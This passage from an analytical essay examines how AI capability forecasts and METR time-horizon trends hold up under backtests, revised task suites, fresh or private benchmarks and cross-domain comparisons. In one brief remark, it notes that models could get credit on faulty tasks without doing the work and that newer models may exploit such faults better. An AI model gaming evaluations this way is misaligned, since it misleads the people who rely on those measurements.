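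Data cut off at an earlier date can also reflect later knowledge. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes how this happens when researchers backtest language models on world events, and two of the problems it describes also apply to trend lines. One is survivorship bias. If a company closes, few people later think to write a question about its revenue for that year, although the question would have been reasonable beforehand. AI records have similar gaps. When METR revised its task suite in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer available.

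The other problem is that people revise old records. Paleka and colleagues give the example of Enron, which in 2002 drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many databases no longer hold the original figures. METR has also revised its estimates, for better reasons than Enron's. The estimated horizon of OpenAI's o3 was 92 minutes in a post in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), about 110 minutes in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the published version of METR's original paper, and 121 minutes after the January revision.

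Revisions to METR's figures can noticeably change a backtest. For example, an exponential trend through the original GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended 13 months beyond the latter, reaches 3.4 hours with METR's old figures of 5.4 and 56 minutes. With the revised figures of 3.5 and 60 minutes, it reaches 4.8 hours. The second forecast is 40% higher, even though the cutoff and formula are the same.

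### Six formulas for predicting benchmark scores

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic backtest of AI benchmark forecasts. It compares six ways of predicting the best score on a benchmark from either a model's release date or the computation used to train it.

Two of the methods predict the score directly from that input, x, as σ(ax + b), where σ is the same S-shaped function as in Epoch's formula. The other four first predict an intermediate measure of general ability, z, using a straight line, z = cx + d, fitted to frontier models. They then predict the score from z using σ(ez + f), fitted to all models. The measure z is either the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers, or PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation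 among models.

Substituting the line into the second formula gives σ(ecx + ed + f), which has the same shape as the direct method, so the indirect method adds no flexibility to the curve. Any benefit comes from using more data to fit the parameters, since data from models well behind the frontier can still be used to estimate how general ability relates to a particular benchmark.

For the backtest, they sorted 38 models by release date into four groups of similar size. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. They did this for six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, and scored only the predictions for frontier models. To avoid leaks, they calculated PC-1 without the target benchmark and only from data available by each cutoff. The errors below are root mean square errors,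 so 0.10 means a typical miss of about ten percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | From training computation | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Predicting from release date through PC-1 worked best. For their forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues instead used Elo, which came second, because nearly every public frontier model had an Elo rating and many lacked the benchmark scores needed to calculate PC-1. They ruled out training computation because companies had mostly stopped disclosing it.

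These errors probably make the methods look more accurate than they are. A winner picked from six noisy results tends to have been partly lucky, and there were few frontier models to average out the luck. Some test windows were only two months long, so the backtest provides little evidence about forecasts a year ahead. The six benchmarks also tested question answering, whereas the forecasts were about agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps.

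### How their forecasts turned out

Pimpale and colleagues chose a formula by backtest, then registered forecasts for January 2026. They made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, meaning the effort people put into the software, tools and prompts around a model. Elicitation can affect scores a lot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' own simple software and 62.2% with the best public set-up.

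The outcomes here are the record scores used to resolve the AI Digest survey, so the high-elicitation forecasts are the right comparison. RE-Bench had only a low-elicitation forecast.

| Benchmark | Low elicitation | High elicitation | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.13, on five of the seven tasks |

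The high-elicitation forecasts missed by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 16 on Cybench, for a root mean square error of 12 points. That isn't much worse than the 9.5 points in the backtest, considering how much further ahead these forecasts reached. On both benchmarks, the formula was slightly more accurate than the median of AI Digest's human forecasters. It was far less accurate than they were on RE-Bench, though Pimpale and colleagues had warned that the METR scores they used for that forecast involved little elicitation.

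They also forecast when SWE-bench Verified scores would reach 90%, with a best estimate of March 2026 and a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in early April, according to a discussion under *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* on the forum LessWrong. The formula was too optimistic about January but almost exactly right about the spring. Scores rose from roughly 75% in August 2025 to 80.9% in December, then jumped 13 points in about four months, so how accurate the smooth curve looks depends a lot on the month in which someone checks it.

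The forecast interval for RE-Bench was too wide to test much, because it covered almost any outcome that people seriously expected. The best estimate for reaching a score of 1, the level of a human expert, was December 2026, and the 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. Gemini 3 Pro's five-task average passed 1 about a year before the best estimate and still fell well inside the interval.

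### Epoch's trend, cut off in September 2024

Ho and colleagues tested a single cutoff, September 2024. They fitted a straight line to their capability scores for frontier models released before then and extended it over the following year. Capability rose slightly faster than the line.

They attribute this to reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering. Every model that set a new record after the cutoff was of this type, including o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ho and colleagues had used hindsight to make the test harder, placing the cutoff just before these models arrived. Since this was about the worst possible moment for the forecast, the small miss is more reassuring than it would be if they had chosen a cutoff that favored the trend.

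But reasoning models may not be the whole explanation. Ho and colleagues found that the trend broke in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview. If that date is right, progress was already speeding up, and a line fitted mostly to the slower years would have predicted too little progress even without a new kind of model. The date is estimated from few frontier models, so it could easily be several months off.

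A strict version of this test would re-estimate every score using only the results published by September 2024, to reproduce what a forecaster could have known then. Removing later models from the list would not be enough, because the method estimates all models and benchmarks together. A result from 2025 can change a benchmark's estimated difficulty, and therefore the score of a model from 2023.

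### METR's trend, extended backwards

Kwa and colleagues tested their trend in the opposite direction, starting with nine models from 2023 and 2024 on tasks that took people at least a minute. They found that the horizon doubled about every six months. But only two of the models were from 2023, and with the 2024 models alone, the doubling time fell to about three months. They concluded that no extrapolation from this data would be robust.

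Kwa and colleagues also checked the trend against older models. GPT-2 and GPT-3 fail nearly every task that takes a person a minute, so the researchers wrote 66 tasks that take seconds, all before seeing how any AI did on them. The older models' results fell close to the trend line extended back from recent models. The doubling time was 212 days for 2019–2025 and 191 days for 2023–2025, a difference of about 10%.

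This was a better test than most backtests, because the old models hadn't yet been measured when the first line was fitted to the new ones. It also extrapolated a long way, since GPT-2 and GPT-4 are about seven doublings apart at the slower rate and nearly eight at the faster one. Choosing the wrong rate would therefore misplace GPT-2's horizon by a factor of only 1.7. The two doubling times aren't independent, though, because both estimates include the models from 2023–2025.

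The recent rate had predicted the past well, but it stopped matching the past once models up to November 2025 were included. METR's doubling time since 2023 fell to 165 days on the old tasks and 131 days on the revised ones, compared with 196 days for the whole period.

### A worked example

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, and Kwa and colleagues put its horizon at about 50 minutes. If the horizon doubles every d months, then 13 months later it should be

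50 × 2^(13/d) minutes

With the long-run doubling time of seven months, the extrapolation gives 50 minutes × 3.6, or about 3 hours. With a doubling time of four months, which is closer to the pace since 2024, it gives 50 minutes × 9.5, or about 8 hours.

METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 was at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Going from 50 minutes to 16 hours takes 4.3 doublings, or about one every three months. The ends of the interval correspond to doubling times of 3.9 and 2.2 months. The seven-month forecast was too low by a factor of five, and the four-month forecast was just below the interval.

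METR had changed its task suite in between, which makes this comparison a little unfair. The revised suite gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 60 minutes. The table below starts from there and compares the same two doubling times with METR's estimates for five later models on the revised tasks:

| Model | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | METR's estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
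| o3, April 2025 | 1h 11m | 1h 20m | 2h 1m (1h 14m to 3h 21m) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1h 42m | 2h 33m | 3h 34m (1h 57m to 8h) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2h 26m | 4h 44m | 5h 20m (2h 50m to 12h 9m) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3h 5m | 7h 10m | about 12h (5h 18m to 66h) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 3h 37m | 9h 31m | at least 16h (8h 30m to 55h) |

In every row, the seven-month forecast is below the interval, and the four-month forecast is inside it but below METR's central estimate. These aren't five separate tests, because all the forecasts start from one model and all the estimates share one set of tasks. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, after publishing the figures in the first three rows.

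The old suite gives a different result. Starting from its estimate of 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the seven-month forecasts for o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 all fall inside METR's original intervals. Those intervals were very wide. METR (2026) gave Opus 4.5 a range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and stressed that the error bars should be taken seriously. At the end of 2025, an analyst could therefore fairly have reported that the seven-month rate had passed all three tests, though it failed all three a month later, when the records were revised. The intervals also cover only the uncertainty in each model's own horizon. With a full prediction interval, which also allows for scatter around the trend, the seven-month rate might have passed in the first few rows even on the new suite.

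The last two rows are also weaker evidence because the suite was running out of hard tasks. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) called it nearly saturated. Only 31 of its tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. If those time estimates are too long, the newest models' horizons are too long as well. But the time estimates would have to be more than twice the true times to bring even the lower end of the Mythos Preview interval down to the seven-month forecast, and more than four times the true times to bring the central estimate down to it.

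### Growth without a constant rate

Forecasting 3 hours meant predicting that the horizon would keep growing and that it would double every seven months. The horizon did keep growing, but not at that constant rate. A forecast of no growth would have been 50 minutes, and the lower end of the interval for Mythos Preview is ten times that. Luck among equally able models would be unlikely to raise the record tenfold in 13 months.

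The scale doesn't explain the speed-up either. Nguyen and Fithian found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for AI. The best models' time horizons passed through this range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If ability had improved steadily, horizons should have grown more slowly after that, but they grew faster. Uncertainty in the human completion times is also unlikely to explain the speed-up, since ErnestScribbler found that it changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

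In hindsight, it is easy to find a rate that would have worked. The three-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found in the 2024 models, and considered too fragile to extrapolate, gives a horizon of 17 hours for March 2026. Epoch's capability scores imply a similar rate. Ho and colleagues found that a model's horizon is roughly proportional to e^(3.69C), where C is its score. With that conversion, the frontier's rise of 0.35 units a year before April 2024 corresponds to a doubling time of 6.4 months, and the rise of 0.69 units a year afterwards to 3.3 months. This isn't independent confirmation, because Ho and colleagues fitted the conversion to METR's horizons. And nobody in March 2025 had a good reason to prefer three months to four or seven. If an analyst now cuts the data to 2024, extends the line and reports a near-perfect result, that result mostly reflects their knowledge of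 what happened.

The rate may have changed again since. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast on a capability index since October 2025 as before. METR thinks AI itself probably drove much of the gain but has no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't easily check METR's assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's newest horizon measurements, by Kinniment and colleagues, use new tasks, so they can't simply be added to the table above.

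An error in the growth rate shifts a long forecast much more than an error in the starting level. Kwa and colleagues calculated this for a horizon of one month of human work, starting from o1's 39 minutes. At their long-run rate, reaching it would take about 4.8 years. The date would be 0.6 years later if o1's true horizon were half as long, and 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long.

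## Measuring the same trend on fresh tasks

Forecasts and backtests can't detect whether developers have steadily trained models towards a test, because they compare the trend with more results from the same kind of test. Researchers can check for this by running old and new models on fresh tasks and seeing whether the newer models are as far ahead as they were on the original test.

### Comparing slopes as well as levels

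Models often score lower on a fresh version of a benchmark. The fresh tasks may simply be harder, although people tend to take the drop as a sign of cheating. How the drop varies with release date is more useful to know than the drop itself. The four models in this table and their results are invented.

| Invented model | Release | Horizon on old tasks | Fresh tasks, if the drop is constant | Fresh tasks, if the drop widens |
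|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2024 | 10 min | 5 min | 10 min |
| B | July 2024 | 20 min | 10 min | 16 min |
| C | January 2025 | 40 min | 20 min | 25 min |
| D | July 2025 | 80 min | 40 min | 40 min |

On the old tasks, the horizon doubles every six months. If every model loses half its horizon on fresh tasks, the doubling time is still six months. If the drop widens from nothing for model A to half for model D, the doubling time on fresh tasks is nine months. Model D has the same results in both cases, so testing only the newest model couldn't distinguish them.

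The share of the old slope that fails to carry over is

1 − (doubling time on old tasks / doubling time on fresh tasks)

When the drop widens, this is 1 − 6/9 = 1/3, so a third of the apparent progress came from training towards the old tasks, leaked answers, or some other difference between the two sets.

Models older than the original test make good controls, because nobody could have trained them towards its tasks. If such a model also does worse on the fresh tasks, those tasks are probably harder, and researchers can subtract its drop in score from the newer models' drops. Matching the difficulty exactly therefore matters less for measuring the slope of a trend than for measuring its level, as long as extra difficulty affects all the models alike.

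Percentage scores need converting to the logit scale before drops are compared. Suppose a fresh test is one logit harder for every model. A model that scored 50% on the old test would then score 27%, one that scored 90% would score 77%, and one that scored 98% would score 95%. The drop shrinks from 23 points to 3, although the difference in difficulty is the same. In raw percentage points, better models' old scores would look less inflated, which could hide a gap that was widening on the logit scale.

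### Leaked answers and ordinary practice

*BAITBENCH* (2026) summarises several ways that test answers can reach a model. Training data may contain the test questions. Developers can search for exact copies and delete them, but this doesn't catch paraphrases, near-duplicates, or datasets derived from the benchmark. Information can also leak without any test question entering the training data. If a company scores fifty versions of a model on the same test and keeps the best one, it has selected a model that suits that test.

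Fresh tasks guard well against all of these as long as they aren't near-copies of the old ones, but less well against ordinary practice. Training a model on thousands of programming exercises will raise its score on both old and fresh programming tasks. Whether this counts as inflation depends on the claim. The practice is part of the progress if the claim is that AI is getting better at programming, but fresh programming tasks can't test whether AI is getting better at intellectual work in general.

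### The ImageNet and GSM1k retests

ImageNet is a collection of photographs that software has to sort into a thousand categories. Researchers had compared their systems on the same test images for years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the original procedure to build a new test set of 10,000 images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the systems hardly changed. Each extra point on the old images corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ones, so the better systems lost slightly less. If researchers had been fitting their systems to the old images, we would expect the better systems to have lost more.

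The size of the drop depended heavily on how they chose the images. They had asked online workers whether each photograph matched its label. When they kept only the images that workers most often said matched, the average drop of 12 points became a gain of 2. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later found a bias in how the team had matched the new images to the old. Correcting it left 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained.

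GSM1k applied the same idea to language models. It is a new version of GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems that developers had used since 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 new problems without help from AI, and matched them to the old ones on the share that people could solve, the number of steps and the size of the answers. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. Scores dropped for nearly every size of model in certain families, such as Phi and Mistral, but dropped little or not at all for the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Drops also tended to be larger for models that assigned a high probability to the exact wording of GSM8K problems, which suggests that these models had partly memorised the problems.

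The inflation in GSM8K scores therefore depended more on the developer than on the release date. A trend drawn through the leading models would have held on fresh problems, whereas a chart of small open models would have overstated the ability of some model families relative to others.

### Refreshed and private tests since 2025

Writing a thousand problems by hand is slow, and the problems are fresh only until developers get hold of them. Some organisations instead take tasks from a source that keeps producing new ones. *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on mathematics competitions soon after each takes place, and uses human contestants' results to adjust for differences in difficulty between years. After this adjustment, most models did 10 to 20 points better on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, than their 2025 results would predict. The 2024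 problems and solutions were widely available online by then.

Other organisations keep some tasks private. SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI released in September 2025, has one set of programming problems from public code and another from the private code of start-up companies. GPT-5 solved about 23% of the public set and 15% of the private one, and Claude Opus 4.1 solved about 23% and 18%. The cause of the drop is unclear, because commercial code may be harder to work on than public code. The two models also came out within days of each other, so their results can't be used to estimate the slope of the trend.

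On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, GPT-5.2 Pro did better on the problems OpenAI couldn't see. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to most of its problems, but Epoch AI withholds some. In January 2026, Epoch AI reported that the model solved 5 of the 28 problems in that tier that OpenAI could see and 10 of the 20 that it couldn't. The withheld problems may have been easier by chance, but if the score depended on leaked answers, the model would probably have done better on the problems OpenAI could see.

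These tests are good at detecting inflated scores, though none of them measures a long trend on fresh tasks. That would require continuing to run old models on new problems, but organisations usually want to know about the latest models, companies withdraw old ones, and an old model that fails nearly every problem in a hard new set adds little information.

### Giving every model the same preparation

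If researchers can't find tasks that no model has been trained for, they can train every model for the task before testing it. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) did this with 56 language models of between 70 million and 70 billion parameters in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They define training on the test task as any use of knowledge about a test during training. For example, developers may add question-and-answer data to a model's pretraining. They may also choose the mix of training text that gives the best benchmark scores, as the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 did. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider this cheating, but models are hard to compare if some developers do more of it than others.

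They divided the models at November 2023, because reports on models from about then onwards begin to mention such practices. They then fitted this formula:

accuracy = α·max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here C is the computation used in training, r is the score a model would get by guessing, and c is the point at which a model starts to beat that score. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The number of interest is θ, the average lead of newer models over older ones trained with the same amount of computation.

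They measured θ twice, before and after giving every model the same extra training. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the extra training used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests. For GSM8K, it used about 600,000 mathematics problems.

| Lead of newer models at equal computation | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
| After the same extra training for all | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |

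After the extra training, 7% of the newer models' lead remained on MMLU and 3% on GSM8K, and neither difference was statistically significant. The older models had gained far more from the training, and some rose from chance level to well above it. We would expect this if the newer models had already had similar practice.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then produced the lead artificially by giving some older models the extra training. The trained versions led the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models had. When both versions received the extra training, the lead fell to 0.6 points on each test.

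A further experiment helps to separate the effect of practice from that of memorised answers. Researchers usually score ARC and HellaSwag by checking which answer a model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, and newer models had no significant lead in that format. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the same questions in the style of MMLU, with four listed options, the newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. Memorised answers should have helped in either format, so the newer models had probably become better at answering multiple-choice questions.

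This is the clearest case so far of an artifact in measured AI progress, but it covers only part of that progress. The formula holds computation constant, while frontier models used more of it every year. After the extra training, the apparent gain from using the same computation better disappeared, but scores still rose with computation, and more regularly than before. The share of the variation that the formula explained rose from 94% to 99% on MMLU and from 90% to 96% on GSM8K.

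It is also not entirely clear what the older models learned from the extra training. The hundred thousand multiple-choice questions probably taught them the format more than the subject matter, but the 600,000 mathematics problems may well have taught them mathematics. In that case, the newer models' lead on GSM8K was real when they were released, and the experiment shows only that the older models could have gained the same ability with little extra training.

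The models in this experiment also predate most of the trend now under debate. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found similar results on five further benchmarks and for 36 models trained to follow instructions, but they studied question answering, not agents working for hours. Outsiders can't give the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google identical extra training, so nobody has run an equal-preparation experiment on METR's trend.

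### METR's revised suite of January 2026

METR has changed its tasks twice since it published its trend, which gives two rough substitutes for such an experiment. In January 2026 it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53. If companies had been training towards the original tasks, replacing some of them should have lowered the horizons of newer models relative to older ones. The opposite happened, as the results that METR published for both suites show:

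| Model | Release | Original tasks | Revised tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4 (later version) | November 2023 | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 min | 101 min | +18% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
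| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

Between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on the original tasks and 6.5 times on the revised ones, which shortens the average doubling time from 5.6 months to 5.0. About four-fifths of the change comes from GPT-4's lower estimate on the revised tasks. Among the five models from 2025, the changes in estimated horizon have no obvious relation to release date. So the revision is evidence against a widening gap, but much weaker evidence that progress was faster than METR first measured.

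The revised suite is also a weaker test of the trend on fresh tasks because 155 of its 228 tasks, about two-thirds, came from the original suite, some in altered form. A proper comparison would score every model on the 73 new tasks alone. METR has published its data for both suites, which should make this possible.

The added tasks also all came from HCAST, an existing METR collection. METR had left them out of the original suite because they hadn't yet passed its quality checks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the HCAST paper describes each task and how long it takes people, and that most of METR's tasks between one minute and 16 hours come from HCAST. A company could have used those descriptions to decide what to train its models on, and cybersecurity contests would have been a promising place to start. Such training would have helped as much with the added tasks as with the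 original ones, so the January comparison would not have detected it.

When METR revised the tasks, it also changed the software that runs them. On the original tasks, the software change alone lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164 minutes, which would steepen the trend. But it slightly lowered the horizons of o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, and on the revised tasks it made almost no difference for the three models METR tested. METR attributes most of the changes in its estimates to the revised tasks and to random variation between runs.

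When revising its task suite, METR removed or redefined 55 of the 170 original tasks, about a third, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or a model could get credit without doing the work. Freshly written tasks are likely to have similar, undiscovered faults. These faults may therefore explain part of any gap between results on old and fresh tasks, and newer models may be better at exploiting them.

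### The longer tasks of November 2026

As the revised suite ran out of hard tasks, small technical choices began to affect the measured horizons of new models more than those of old ones. When METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, while earlier models' moved less. A 20% cut equals only five weeks of progress at the current pace, but it was a sign that the suite was reaching its limit.

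METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, introduced a new set of tasks called Time Horizon 2 (TH2). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended work. On the January suite and TH2 combined, the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

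On the January suite, it had doubled every 4.3 months since 2023 and every 2.9 months since 2024. The new figure lies between the two, so the new tasks didn't visibly break the trend. If the earlier pace had depended on companies knowing METR's particular tasks, we would expect the newest models to fall well below the trend line on TH2.

However, a single rate fitted across two suites can hide a difference between the rates on each. Suppose the horizon doubled every three months for two years on the old tasks, then every nine months for the next eight months on the new ones. The average doubling time over the whole period would still be 3.6 months. To rule this out, we would need to fit a separate slope to TH2 results from several models released at different times.

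Old models can't help much with that. Under the illustrative numbers used earlier, GPT-4 has about a 0.4% chance of success on a 40-hour task. It would probably fail all of a hundred such tasks, and so would a model twice as good. The week-long tasks therefore extend the trend to stronger models, but they don't retest the part from GPT-4 to the models of 2025. That would take fresh tasks that last minutes or a few hours.

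### Does a new suite from METR count as fresh?

A model can't have memorised a solution to an unpublished task, whether METR or someone else wrote the task. The bigger risk is that tasks stop being fresh once METR uses them, because running a model usually means sending the task to a company's servers. When other firms host an open model, METR requires them to keep no data from its private tasks.

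The choice of tasks depends a great deal on who writes them. METR's staff have their own ideas about what makes a good task, so their new tasks are likely to have similar strengths and blind spots to those of their old ones. Until November they also wanted tasks that a program could grade. Suppose reinforcement learning has made models unusually good at long, well-specified programming projects. New projects of that type would confirm the trend even if models lagged on other work. That lag would show up only on tasks of a different kind or in suites built by other organisations.

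So TH2 is a fairly strong test of whether companies trained on METR's own tasks. The open-ended part of the update is more useful for testing whether they trained on the type of task METR prefers, since TH2 tests that only weakly.

### When people estimate the human times

The accuracy of a time horizon depends on the human times used to calculate it. For its earlier tasks, METR paid skilled professionals to complete them as quickly as they could, under the same conditions as the AI, and took the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Nguyen and Fithian report that a task typically had about four attempts. For 29% of the tasks in the January suite, METR had too few valid results and used an expert's estimate instead.

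This method takes a lot of working time when tasks are a week long. Four attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours, so timing a hundred such tasks would take 16,000 hours, or about eight years of one person's full-time work. Most of the human times in TH2 are therefore estimates.

An error common to both suites wouldn't change the slope, but an error in only the new tasks would, because the newest models' horizons depend most on those tasks. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon doubles 3.3 times in a year. If the times in TH2 are twice as long as they should be, one of those doublings isn't real, and the true doubling time for that year is 5.1 months. If they are half as long, it is 2.8 months. Over three years, the same twofold overestimate would change the doubling time only from 3.6 to 4.0 months. Errors in estimated times therefore have little effect on the long trend, but they can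 greatly weaken any claim that progress sped up or slowed down this year.

The error could also grow with the length of the task. Suppose experts estimate that one task takes 16 times longer than another when it really takes ten times longer, and that they overestimate at this rate across all task lengths. Then each apparent doubling is only about 0.83 of a real one, and a measured doubling time of 3.6 months is really 4.3 months. Collecting more years of data would not correct this.

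The direction of the errors is unclear. ErnestScribbler found that including failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raises horizons by 28–47%. Even if the oldest model's horizon rose by 28% and the newest's by 47%, this would add only a fifth of a doubling to the trend. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether the people who attempted the harder tasks were more skilled than those who did the easier ones. If they were, they would have finished faster than the others would have, so METR's recorded times for the hard tasks would be too short and the true trend would be steeper than the measured one. ErnestScribbler published this analysis nine days after the November update and asked METR for the data needed to check.

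Knowing how the models did can also bias people's time estimates. An expert who hears that every model failed a task may estimate that it would take a person longer. Recording the estimates before running any model would prevent this. METR could also have professionals complete a random sample of perhaps ten long tasks and compare their times with the estimates. That wouldn't give an accurate time for each task, but it could reveal a twofold error across the suite.

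### Tasks that need judgment

In one of the November update's open-ended tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another task, models had to score philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is often sceptical of fast AI timelines, welcomed the more creative tasks and wasn't surprised by the results.

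These results show how well agents perform, not how fast they are improving. METR had already found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop a lot when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. But in the original study, Kwa and colleagues found that success rates were rising at similar speeds on the messier and the cleaner tasks, and a constant gap between the two does not change the trend.

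METR's ratings give some evidence of progress on the evaluation-design tasks too. It rated models "clearly below the bar" a year ago and rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". That is a real improvement on work that companies can't easily turn into automatically graded exercises. But two verbal grades a year apart don't give a rate to compare with 3.6 months. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

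The best hint of a widening gap comes from the tasks that employees at AI companies give models in the course of their work. These tasks are about as fresh as possible, since nobody wrote them as a test. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on them than on the tasks in METR's original suite. Naam found slow growth in OpenAI's internal horizon, which would match the last column of the invented table if it continued beyond the four months measured so far. Running several generations of models on the same sample of employees' tasks would give a firmer answer, with the same people judging the results without knowing which model produced them.

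## Comparing trends across independently built task suites

If METR's trend came from the way METR chooses tasks, suites that other people built from other material should show a different trend. A similar trend in those suites is therefore evidence against explanations that involve only METR's tasks, such as an accidental spacing of difficulty or training aimed at METR's suite. A cause that affects every suite, such as a shared preference for work that a program can grade, could still explain the similarity.

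Suites can agree on the direction, form and rate of progress. They easily agree on direction, because even a badly designed suite will probably show that GPT-5 is better than GPT-4. They agree on form if an exponential describes progress on each suite, and on rate if the doubling times match. A claim such as "the horizon doubles every four months" holds beyond one set of tasks only if suites agree on rate.

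### METR's nine-benchmark comparison

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated time horizons on nine existing benchmarks, covering subjects from mathematics contests to self-driving. Many publish only one overall percentage for each model. That isn't enough to estimate both a model's horizon and how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer, so for those benchmarks METR assumed the steepness matched the average from its own suite.

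This assumption affects the measured rate. In METR's formula the horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes, where a is higher for abler models and b is the steepness. If a rises by g each year and b stays the same, the horizon doubles g/b times a year, so

doubling time = b/g years

METR assumed that b was 0.6. If the yearly gain, g, is 1.8 (an illustrative value), the horizon doubles every four months. With the same g and a b of 0.3, it doubles every two months. METR could check its assumption on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems with separate results for easy, medium and hard ones. The true b there was well above 0.6, so assuming 0.6 made progress look faster than it was.

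The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, mathematics contests and programming, and these horizons doubled every two to six months. The doubling time was about three months on a mock version of the AIME. Horizons for operating a computer or browsing the web were far shorter and lagged by about two years, but they grew at a similar rate. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

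Self-driving improved the most slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. METR took the average distance that Tesla cars drove before a person had to take over, converted it into minutes, and multiplied by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). If takeovers happen at a constant rate, the result is the length of drive that a car has a 50% chance of completing without one. The figure is rough because the data came from volunteers and Tesla may not be the leader in self-driving. But Tesla's software is a different kind of system from the language models behind most of the other results, so this is one of the few series in the comparison where the AI differs as well as the tasks.

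The method broke down for video. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that shallow decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, mostly because length matters so little. METR suspected that long irrelevant stretches were hiding a relationship between length and success, so it ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions whose writers had marked the relevant segments. Each doubling of the relevant length lowered the success rate by 0.9 percentage points, and the confidence interval included zero. METR rejects a horizon when more than half of the models have a b below 0.25. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job didn't predict o1's success either, although the jobs resemble METR's own tasks.

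METR's original study found that horizons on SWE-bench Verified doubled about every 70 days, compared with 104 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. METR attributed the faster rate to errors in annotators' estimates of how long the problems take people. The annotators had underestimated the times for the easiest problems most, which makes the weaker models' horizons too short and the trend too steep.

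### Separate suites for cybersecurity and mathematics

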